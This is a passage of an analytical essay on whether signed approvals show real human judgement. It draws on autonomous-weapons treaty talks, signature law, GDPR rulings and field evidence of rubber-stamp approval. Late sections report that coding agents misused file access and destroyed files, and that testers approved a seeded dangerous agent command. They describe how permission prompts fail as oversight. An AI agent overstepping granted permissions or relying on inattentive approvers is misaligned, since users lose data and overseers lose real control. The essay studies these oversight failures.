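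Other states have objected in principle to any demand for constant control. Before the experts adopted their text, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control is important, but at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. Bangladesh worried instead that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural.

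The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, takes a position between these. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon. In the ICRC's view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Early control can satisfy this, but only while the circumstances stay as the planner expected.

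The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of an army that uses a civilian bus to carry troops, which makes the bus a lawful target. The bus then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. Someone who approved the attack in the morning, with full information and plenty of time, would by the afternoon have approved the destruction of a civilian bus, and their signature would still verify. The ICRC therefore wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which don't go back to civilian use.

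The early-control position is right about fast systems, but the five conditions still apply when the plan is signed. Whoever signs it needs the information, the understanding, the time and the power to refuse. They also have to know how much circumstances can change before their judgement no longer applies, so the earlier they decide, the tighter the limits need to be. The grid operator's mandate from March would have come much closer to meaningful human control if it had expired after a day or excluded every district with a hospital.

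### The elements of September 2026 and the two years after

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. The report contains "elements of an instrument", meaning material that a later agreement could use.

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. The chair put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. So adding an approval button doesn't take a weapon out of the category if the weapon could also attack without approval.

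The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they pick out the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. A weapon still fits the description if people choose a class of targets and the system finds members of it. Signatures on "that column of vehicles" and "any tank in this area" would pass the same check, but only the first records a human choice of a specific group to attack.

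In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that the description is precise enough. Earlier drafts described components as "functionally integrated", which tied them to the weapon. The adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In a network where one sensor finds a candidate target, a second program validates it and a third node fires, the combination that counts as the weapon may change from one attack to the next, and people may not know it in advance. This makes it harder to identify the human in control, since a person might supervise one node while the judgement happens in another.

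Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarised paragraph 36 of the draft, under which human control and judgement included oversight by a responsible chain of command and limits on the scale, targets, duration, area and number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets and mission parameters, and people had to be able to deactivate the system. All of these requirements except the chain of command concern what people can do to the machine, and none concerns the thinking of the person who approves.

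States then changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had complained that the first phrase, as a single concept, could be read to mean that somebody controls the system continuously, and it welcomed the new wording for separating the two. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both. According to the chair's presentation to the preparatory meeting, the adopted text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly.

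Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version. Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on changes. Roff and Moyes had put predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among their elements of control, and supporters of early control rely on design more than anyone, so dropping those references weakens the text whichever side is right about timing. Panama regretted that the report lacked measures on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

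In October the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a few countries can hold up what a large majority wants.

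They did so in part at the Review Conference in November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and participants settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Until at least 2028, then, a government that claims to keep humans in control can largely decide what that means, which makes the claim hard for rivals to check.

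### A likelihood ratio for understanding

Suppose an auditor has a valid approval and wants to know whether the operator understood what she approved. The auditor can use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio far above 1 supports the claim, a ratio far below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 barely changes how likely the claim is.

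Suppose the auditor thinks, before looking at the record, that there is a 0.6 chance that an operator in this control room understands a given request. An operator who understands it approves with probability 0.95, because she occasionally sees something wrong and refuses. One who doesn't understand it approves with probability 0.99, because he has no particular reason to refuse. These numbers are illustrative. The likelihood ratio for an approval is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96.

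In 1,000 such requests, operators understand 600 and approve 570 of them. They fail to understand 400 and approve 396. Of the 966 approvals, 570 came with understanding:

P(understood | approved) = 570 / 966 ≈ 0.59

The valid approval lowers the auditor's probability that the operator understood from 0.60 to 0.59. By contrast, 30 of the 34 refusals (88%) came from operators who understood.

A valid signature is extremely strong evidence that somebody used the operator's key, because producing one without the key is nearly impossible. People who conclude from this that the operator made the decision wrongly assume that the signature is equally strong evidence for both claims.

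A valid approval barely changes the auditor's estimate from other starting points either. An auditor who began at 0.9 would still be at about 0.9, and one who began at 0.3 would be at 0.29. The assumed approval rates matter more. The 0.99 for operators who don't understand may be too high, since a confused operator may refuse out of caution. If they approve only 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio rises to 1.19 and the auditor's estimate to 0.64. For a valid approval to raise the estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, the ratio would have to be 6, and operators who didn't understand would have to refuse more than four times in five. It would be strange to put such hesitant operators in a control room, but how often real operators approve without judging has to be measured.

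The auditor may also have learned later that the request was bad. An operator who understood it would probably have refused, say nine times in ten, so the ratio falls to 0.10 / 0.99. The signature is then quite strong evidence that the approving operator did not understand the request, and the probability that she did drops from 0.60 to 0.13.

These figures all assume that the operator herself pressed the button. If we use the illustrative probability of 0.84 that a passed check reflects her deliberate act, the chance that she both acted and understood is 0.84 × 0.59, or about 0.50.

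### Whether signing makes people careful

A defender of signed approvals can reply that signing might change how people decide, whereas the calculation assumes they have already decided before they sign. If signing draws the signer's attention to the act, requiring a signature creates some of the understanding the auditor is looking for.

This is a good objection, but it affects the auditor's starting probability rather than the likelihood ratio. Suppose requiring a signature raises the share of requests that operators understand from 0.6 to 0.8. That would be a large gain for the district and its hospital. But the auditor, starting from 0.8 and applying the same ratio of 0.96, would end at 0.79, so an individual signature would still give almost no evidence of whether its signer had been careful.

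Signing could also make signatures more informative if it led operators who don't understand to hold back from signing. This effect would show up as refusals or requests for more information and, judging by the ratio of 6, would have to be large to matter much.

Evidence that signing changes behaviour is weaker than one might expect. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top, before answering, than at the bottom. In 2020 a team that included all the original authors found no such effect in new experiments. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found signs that somebody had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. These studies don't refute the ceremonial effect, because they compared places to sign and measured honesty on a form rather than attention at a console, but the effect has lost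 its best-known experimental support.

Ceremony probably also loses its effect with repeated use, as the queue of identical grey boxes suggests. A grid company that believes in the ceremony could let routine voltage adjustments run under a mandate and ask for a signature only when a request would leave people without power. It could then check whether operators phone the hospital or refuse requests more often than before.

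## How the law treats a signature as evidence of a decision

Long before cryptographic signatures, courts developed two standards for people who signed documents they had not read or did not understand. In contract law, the signature normally binds the signer, whatever they understood. For surgical consent and guilty pleas, the signature is one piece of evidence among several, and a court may find that the signer made no real decision.

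The two standards give weight to different functions of signing. The American Bar Association lists these functions as ceremony, efficiency, evidence and approval. A signature serves as evidence by connecting a document to a person. It serves as approval when, by law or custom, it expresses the signer's consent to the contents or the wish to give them legal effect. Contract law treats a signature much like the stamp on a coin, which spares people from testing the metal. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller borrowed this comparison to describe legal forms in a 1941 article.

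### Signing without reading

Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café in Wales, ordered a cigarette vending machine. Small print on the order form excluded every warranty the law would otherwise have implied. She signed without reading it, the machine broke down, and she sued. *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), the official ICLR law report, notes that the seller had not misrepresented the terms.

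L'Estrange lost her case. According to the summary *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited*, Lord Justice Scrutton held that a signature binds the signer unless there is fraud or misrepresentation, and that it is "wholly immaterial" whether the signer read the document. Lord Justice Maugham agreed but said he regretted the result.

The exception for misrepresentation matters to anyone who approves things on a screen. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a customer took a wedding dress to be cleaned and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The assistant said it excluded liability for certain risks, including damage to beads and sequins. The clause actually excluded liability for any damage, and the dress came back stained. The trial judge, quoted on Trans-Lex, found a misrepresentation of the document's effect, "though a perfectly innocent one", and the Court of Appeal refused to let the cleaners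 rely on the clause. By analogy, an operator whose console showed a six-hour disconnection as a two-hour one would have a good defence even under the contract standard.

Courts are stricter with the signer when an innocent third party has relied on the document. vLex's *Gallie v Lee* describes a 78-year-old widow who had broken her spectacles when her nephew's business associate, Lee, asked her to sign a deed. He told her that it gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to Lee, who mortgaged it to a building society and failed to repay the loan. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld the deed against her estate, partly because the building society had lent in good faith.

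The High Court of Australia gave a fuller defence of the rule in *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004), a dispute over the transport of a temperature-sensitive vaccine. McKendrick, in *Contract Law*, calls the decision a "strong affirmation" of *L'Estrange*. The court reasoned that people who sign a document that plainly affects their legal position lead others to believe either that they have read and approved the terms or that they are willing to take the chance of being bound by them. Others can then rely on the document without finding out which is true.

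So a person who signs a contract doesn't thereby claim to have understood it. Signing without reading is a permissible choice about one's own affairs. Britain's Parliament later softened the effects of *L'Estrange* by restricting unfair exclusion clauses, but courts can still disregard whether anyone read them.

### Surgery and guilty pleas

A surgeon who operates without consent commits a battery, however well the operation goes, so a court has to determine whether the patient agreed. PolyU's *Chatterton v Gerson* summarises an English case in which a doctor operated twice on a patient's painful scar. The pain persisted and she lost feeling in her right leg and foot. She argued that her consent was invalid because nobody had warned her about numbness.

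The patient had signed a form before each operation declaring that someone had explained its nature and effect. Mr Justice Bristow thought such forms were a valuable reminder to everyone of the need for explanation and consent, which is their ceremonial function. But he said a form would be no defence if nobody had explained anything, because the consent would then exist "in form only, not in reality".

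Her claim still failed. As PolyU reports, a patient need only be "informed in broad terms of the nature of the procedure", and she had been. A court can therefore look beyond the signature to what the patient understood, but the consent standard requires little understanding. Doctors have a separate duty, in negligence, to advise patients about risks. The UK Supreme Court strengthened that duty in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, and said that a doctor does not discharge it by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form.

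Clyde & Co's *Consent* (2018), a note by the defendant's lawyers, shows what a court may examine besides the form. The judge weighed the contents of the signed form along with the leaflets the surgeon gave and sent to the patient, the lack of any reasonable alternative treatment, and the surgeon's usual practice and experience. None of this showed directly what the patient had been thinking, but each item made it more or less probable that she had made an informed choice. The written information was important to the outcome. An auditor of the grid company could look for close equivalents, such as the load forecast on the console and the possibility of shorter cuts.

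American criminal law goes further and requires the record to show that the choice was real. In 1966 a court in Alabama appointed a lawyer for Boykin, a 27-year-old charged with five robberies. Three days later he pleaded guilty to all five. So far as the record showed, the judge asked him no questions and he did not address the court. A jury sentenced him to death.

In *Boykin v. Alabama* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed convictions that rested on guilty pleas. A person who pleads guilty gives up the right to a jury trial, the right to confront accusers and the privilege against self-incrimination. The majority held that a court cannot presume a waiver of these rights from a silent record, because a plea that looks regular could result from ignorance, incomprehension or threats. The trial judge has to discuss the plea with the accused and make sure he understands its meaning and consequences.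 The opinion quotes a Pennsylvania court, which said the judge's questions should cover the nature of the charges, the right to a jury trial, the acts that make up the offence and the range of possible sentences.

The majority found Boykin's record inadequate even though it stated that he had appeared in open court with his attorney and pleaded guilty. The record therefore established who had acted, what he had done and when, which is roughly what the grid company's record establishes about its operator.

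Justice Harlan's dissent is the best argument against making the record decisive, because an incomplete record doesn't prove that the defendant failed to understand his plea. Boykin had never claimed that he misunderstood his plea or that anyone forced him, and he didn't try to withdraw it after hearing the judge tell the jury that he might be sentenced to death. Harlan also pointed to Halliday, a federal defendant whose guilty plea a judge had accepted in 1954 without any explicit inquiry. In 1969, only a month before it ruled on Boykin, the Supreme Court let Halliday's conviction stand because lower courts had later found that his plea was voluntary.

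The majority answered that when a judge questions the defendant at the time, later courts don't have to "probe murky memories". The questions take little time to ask, and the state can make sure they are asked. The court later limited the principle in *Parke v. Raley* (1992), where it let Kentucky presume that a conviction was valid when the defendant challenged it years later and no transcript was available.

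Questioning in open court can also become a ritual, since a defendant may answer "yes" to everything on a lawyer's advice. A judge can at least ask the defendant to describe the offence in his own words, which is harder to do without understanding it than answering "yes" or signing a form.

### Stating what a signature means

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a related problem since 1997. Several people sign drug manufacturers' records for different reasons, and an inspector can't tell from a name alone whether the signer wrote, checked or authorised the document. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs the electronic versions of these records. Its section *Signature manifestations*, published in the eCFR, requires a signed record to clearly indicate the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as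 review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must appear whenever someone displays or prints the record.

Other sections of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024) require each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. Organisations must check people's identity before assigning them signatures and have written policies that hold signers accountable for what they sign.

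The grid operator's signature covers the hash of a request, and the mathematics is the same whether she means "I have seen this" or "I authorise this". If the signed data include the words "reviewed and approved", signing without reviewing the request means making a false statement under her own name. She may therefore hesitate to sign without a review, and she can't later say that she was only acknowledging receipt.

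The word "reviewed" is only as informative as the organisation's definition of reviewing. BioPharm International's *Signatures*, an advice column, has a letter from a company whose auditor complained that up to ten reviewers signed a document with names and titles, while nothing defined what each was responsible for reviewing. The columnist replied that the regulations don't provide much detail on this. When ten reviewers sign without defined responsibilities, each can assume that somebody else checked the difficult part, and the document looks more thoroughly reviewed than it was.

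Part 11 also makes repeated signing easier. Someone who signs with a user name and password must enter both the first time, but may enter only one of them for later signatures in the same continuous session. This is a reasonable way to establish identity, because the person has already logged in. But it also removes some of the formality from the twentieth approval in a row, when the signer is more likely to be inattentive.

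### Human review as a gesture

Since 2018, regulators and courts applying the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have had to ask whether a human really took part in a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company could try to avoid the rule altogether by having an employee click "confirm".

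European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines that they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, companies can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and having someone routinely apply a machine's output without any influence on the result doesn't count as involvement. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. According to a passage of the guidelines quoted in Zwenne's Dutch lecture slides (2022), a decision is not solely automated if the machine produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in making the final decision.

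Under the guidelines, companies should also identify and record how much humans are involved and at what stage. A signature is a good record of the stage but a poor record of how much the person was involved.

Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud tested the rule in the Netherlands. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber told the court that software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its employees had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

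The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. Uber still maintained that people in its Kraków office had investigated every case by hand, but the judges found no evidence that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in words quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions.

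Both courts heard essentially the same description of a procedure but differed over what a company has to show. The lower court accepted an account of how decisions were supposed to be made, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the people involved had made a difference. Two valid signatures on each deactivation would have shown that two employees took part, but the appeal court doubted whether their part was more than symbolic.

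CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reports that in August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account deactivations, citing the "complete absence of human intervention". Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. The authority says Uber sometimes automated permanent deactivations of drivers with low ratings, but Uber denies ever having done so. On the authority's account, this case is easier than the one from 2023 because no human reviewed the decisions, so nobody needed to assess how much attention a reviewer had paid.

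A nominal reviewer can also deprive people of other rights. The GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether this covers every kind of automated decision or only those that Article 22 governs. On the narrower reading, a company would avoid the duty to explain by adding a reviewer who always agrees, unless someone proved that the reviewer had no real influence on the decision.

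The United Kingdom put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the new provisions, which have applied since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify. The Act also relaxed the old restriction by letting organisations fully automate decisions that don't rely on sensitive data such as health records, provided they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

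The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, wrote its guidance on AI under the earlier law, but the guidance explains "meaningful" more fully than the statute does. It says reviewers must have an active role, weigh and interpret the machine's recommendation, and have the authority to go against it. It also tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the output. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated, so a thousand signed approvals with no refusals could be evidence against the organisation.

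### Abilities and names in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build and supply them so that the people overseeing them can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
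- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

These match the working conditions for control fairly well, particularly information, understanding and real alternatives. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, so a company could satisfy it with an excellent console and a trained operator who, on a particular day, approved everything without thinking.

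The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. Article 12 requires the system to log when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that produced the match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

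A digital signature would suit that log well, since the log needs to identify people reliably. Article 12's list does not cover what the two people looked at, how long they took or why they agreed. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. The system would then record two names whether both people compared the faces carefully or one simply followed the other.

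None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the fields the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not fill the gap left by the weapons talks.

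### Which standard a human-control rule implies

There is a serious case for applying the contract standard to operators. A power station that receives a signed disconnection order can rely on it and act at once, without investigating the operator's state of mind. The standard also makes responsibility clear, and strict liability for what they sign gives operators a strong reason to read it. If "I didn't really read it" were a defence, the least careful operators would have the best excuse. Harlan's complaint also applies here. A regulator that insists on a full record may punish a company whose operator telephoned the hospital but didn't write it down, while passing a company with worse operators and better paperwork. Requiring more documentation can also give operators more forms to click through, and an operator who worries about the inquiry may act too late in an emergency.

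These arguments are good, but they concern who may rely on a signature and who should answer for it. Whether a human exercised control is a separate question, and there the analogy with contract fails. L'Estrange risked her own money. In *Toll*, the signature could mean that the signer had read the terms or was willing to take the risk of not reading them, and the other party didn't need to know which. A rule that a human must decide exists to exclude the second possibility. It protects the residents of the district, the patients in the hospital or the driver who loses an income, and the operator has no authority to take that risk on their behalf.

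The consent and plea cases fit that purpose better, but the operator's case differs in whom the rule protects. A patient can disown consent she did not understand because the rule protects her. The operator's rule protects other people from her carelessness, so she should not be able to disown her approval as easily. The law could therefore hold her to her signature when the question is who approved the disconnection, but not accept it as sufficient proof when the company claims that a human was in control. Part 11 is a sensible model for the operator's side, since it makes people state what their signatures mean and answer for them. The appeal ruling against Uber is a sensible model for the company's side.

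Applying only the contract standard would let the company use its operator's signature both to show that it obeyed the rule and to blame her when something went wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact. The company also has a weak claim to the protection the building society received in the widow's case, because it designed the queue, the grey boxes and the button. That makes it much closer to Lee, or at least to the cleaners who innocently misdescribed their own form.

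The choice of standard matters in practice because the signature leaves so much uncertain. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the probability that the operator both acted deliberately and understood the request was about 0.50. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so the outcome of a case that close depends on who has to prove what. Residents would usually lose if they had to show that nobody exercised judgement, since the evidence is inside the company or the operator's head. Requiring the company to show that someone did gives it a reason to keep better evidence, and it can decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

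## How often people approve without judging

If a company has to show that somebody exercised judgement, it matters how often people approve requests without judging them. The earlier calculation assumed, without measurement, that an operator had a 0.6 chance of understanding a given request. Much of the evidence that journalists and researchers have collected from insurance, war, job centres and programming suggests that 0.6 is too high.

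### Signatures by the thousand

In many American states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. A program called PXDX checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed the denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files.

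According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Since the doctors worked in batches, they probably didn't look at each claim even for a second. A former Cigna doctor said that a batch of fifty took ten seconds.

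Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have since sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. The timing figures are strong evidence because Cigna compiled them for its own managers. Each denial also carried a doctor's authentic signature.

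Much less is certain about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six intelligence officers. One of them, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male. According to Fortune (2024), before the war the army had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

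In a statement quoted by The Conversation, the army replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The statement describes the rule and the officers described the practice, so both may be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since in both a machine takes the first look and a person acts afterwards. The accounts differ on how much vetting happens in between. The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's estimate of his own habit. It is weaker evidence than a company's spreadsheet, and outsiders can't check it without the army's records of individual targets.

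Clerks in Polish job centres could change the profiles that a program assigned to unemployed people, but they questioned fewer than one in a hundred, according to a 2020 article on AI in government by Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca. From 2014 the program sorted people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks entered the answers during an interview, and Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, notes that even a question as open as the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. After criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, the government decided to scrap it by December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

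A clerk who disagreed with the program could also have picked different answers in the interview, which would not show up as a changed profile. So the count may understate how often clerks used their judgement. Equally, the program may usually have been right, but the count can't show that either.

### Prompts from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents provide better data, because the agents ask for permission many times a day and the software logs every answer. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for its coding agent, Claude Code, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. Neither rate proves carelessness, since a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

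Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. This was a seeded test case, meaning a request known to be wrong that is placed among real ones to see whether the person refuses it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a program that screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused.

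On the earlier assumption that people refuse a bad request nine times in ten if they understand it and once in a hundred if they don't, only about 14% of the testers can have understood:

0.90 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.86 ≈ 0.135

An auditor who started from 0.14 instead of 0.6 would doubt almost every approval, including the valid ones with perfect timestamps.

There are reasons to treat the figure with caution. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the figure to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which would make most people less careful. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which tends to make people more careful. Nobody has published a comparable test on operators guarding a live system.

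Programmers describe themselves as more attentive than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. Self-reports can also be inaccurate. In the same study, 73% of survey respondents claimed to fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

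Approving an agent's actions without judging them can lead to damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files, 205 of them from the software site GitHub. They left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without being asked, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. These numbers don't give a rate of careless approval, because the reports don't cover approvals that went well, and people are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss.

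The 80 cases also differ from the others in the evidence they leave. When a programmer switches prompts off, anyone who reads the settings later can see that no one was checking, whereas a programmer who keeps prompts on and clicks through them leaves a record of individual decisions that looks like oversight.

### Why people stop judging

The usual explanation is the number of prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works, and that a single task such as reorganising a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. They describe the users as "OK-button machines". People also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start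 with permission checks off.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. But even near the start, more than four in five testers approved the command. Fatigue can't explain much of that, so showing fewer prompts would probably not have fixed the problem.

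*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this more directly. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given the assistant, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

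| Group | People | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Set standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The people with standing rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they let more excess actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. They individually approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in their group. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's design can't test that explanation.

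Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, and many travellers would be glad of the call. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as excess, so participants who simply liked a suggestion could look careless. The study was also a simulation with no real money or messages, and Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, so assignment was not fully random. However, the groups reported feeling about equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to what people allow.

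Uninformative prompts explain some failures better than user fatigue does. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so even an alert programmer can't judge it from the prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which a user permanently allows a file search inside a sales folder and the agent later uses the same permission to search the whole home directory.

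Li and colleagues built a prompt that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the current folder. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones with the usual prompt. This shows that the wording of a prompt changes what people agree to, but not that they thought harder about it. The trial was also small.

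Anthropic's data fit the same explanation. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes something the user cares about, while a permission request often shows a line of code. Plans are also more likely to be wrong in ways the user notices, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. Still, the plan rejections suggest that users are able to say no.

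Pressure to agree is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from workplaces. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Kuziemski and Misuraca report that Polish clerks left profiles unchanged for reasons that included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the algorithm was objective. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) studied the same clerks and argue in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that oversight depends on policy, the organisation and professional norms as well as on the technology and the limits of human attention. If they are right, a better-designed screen would not have changed much, because only clerks who overrode the program had to justify their decision.

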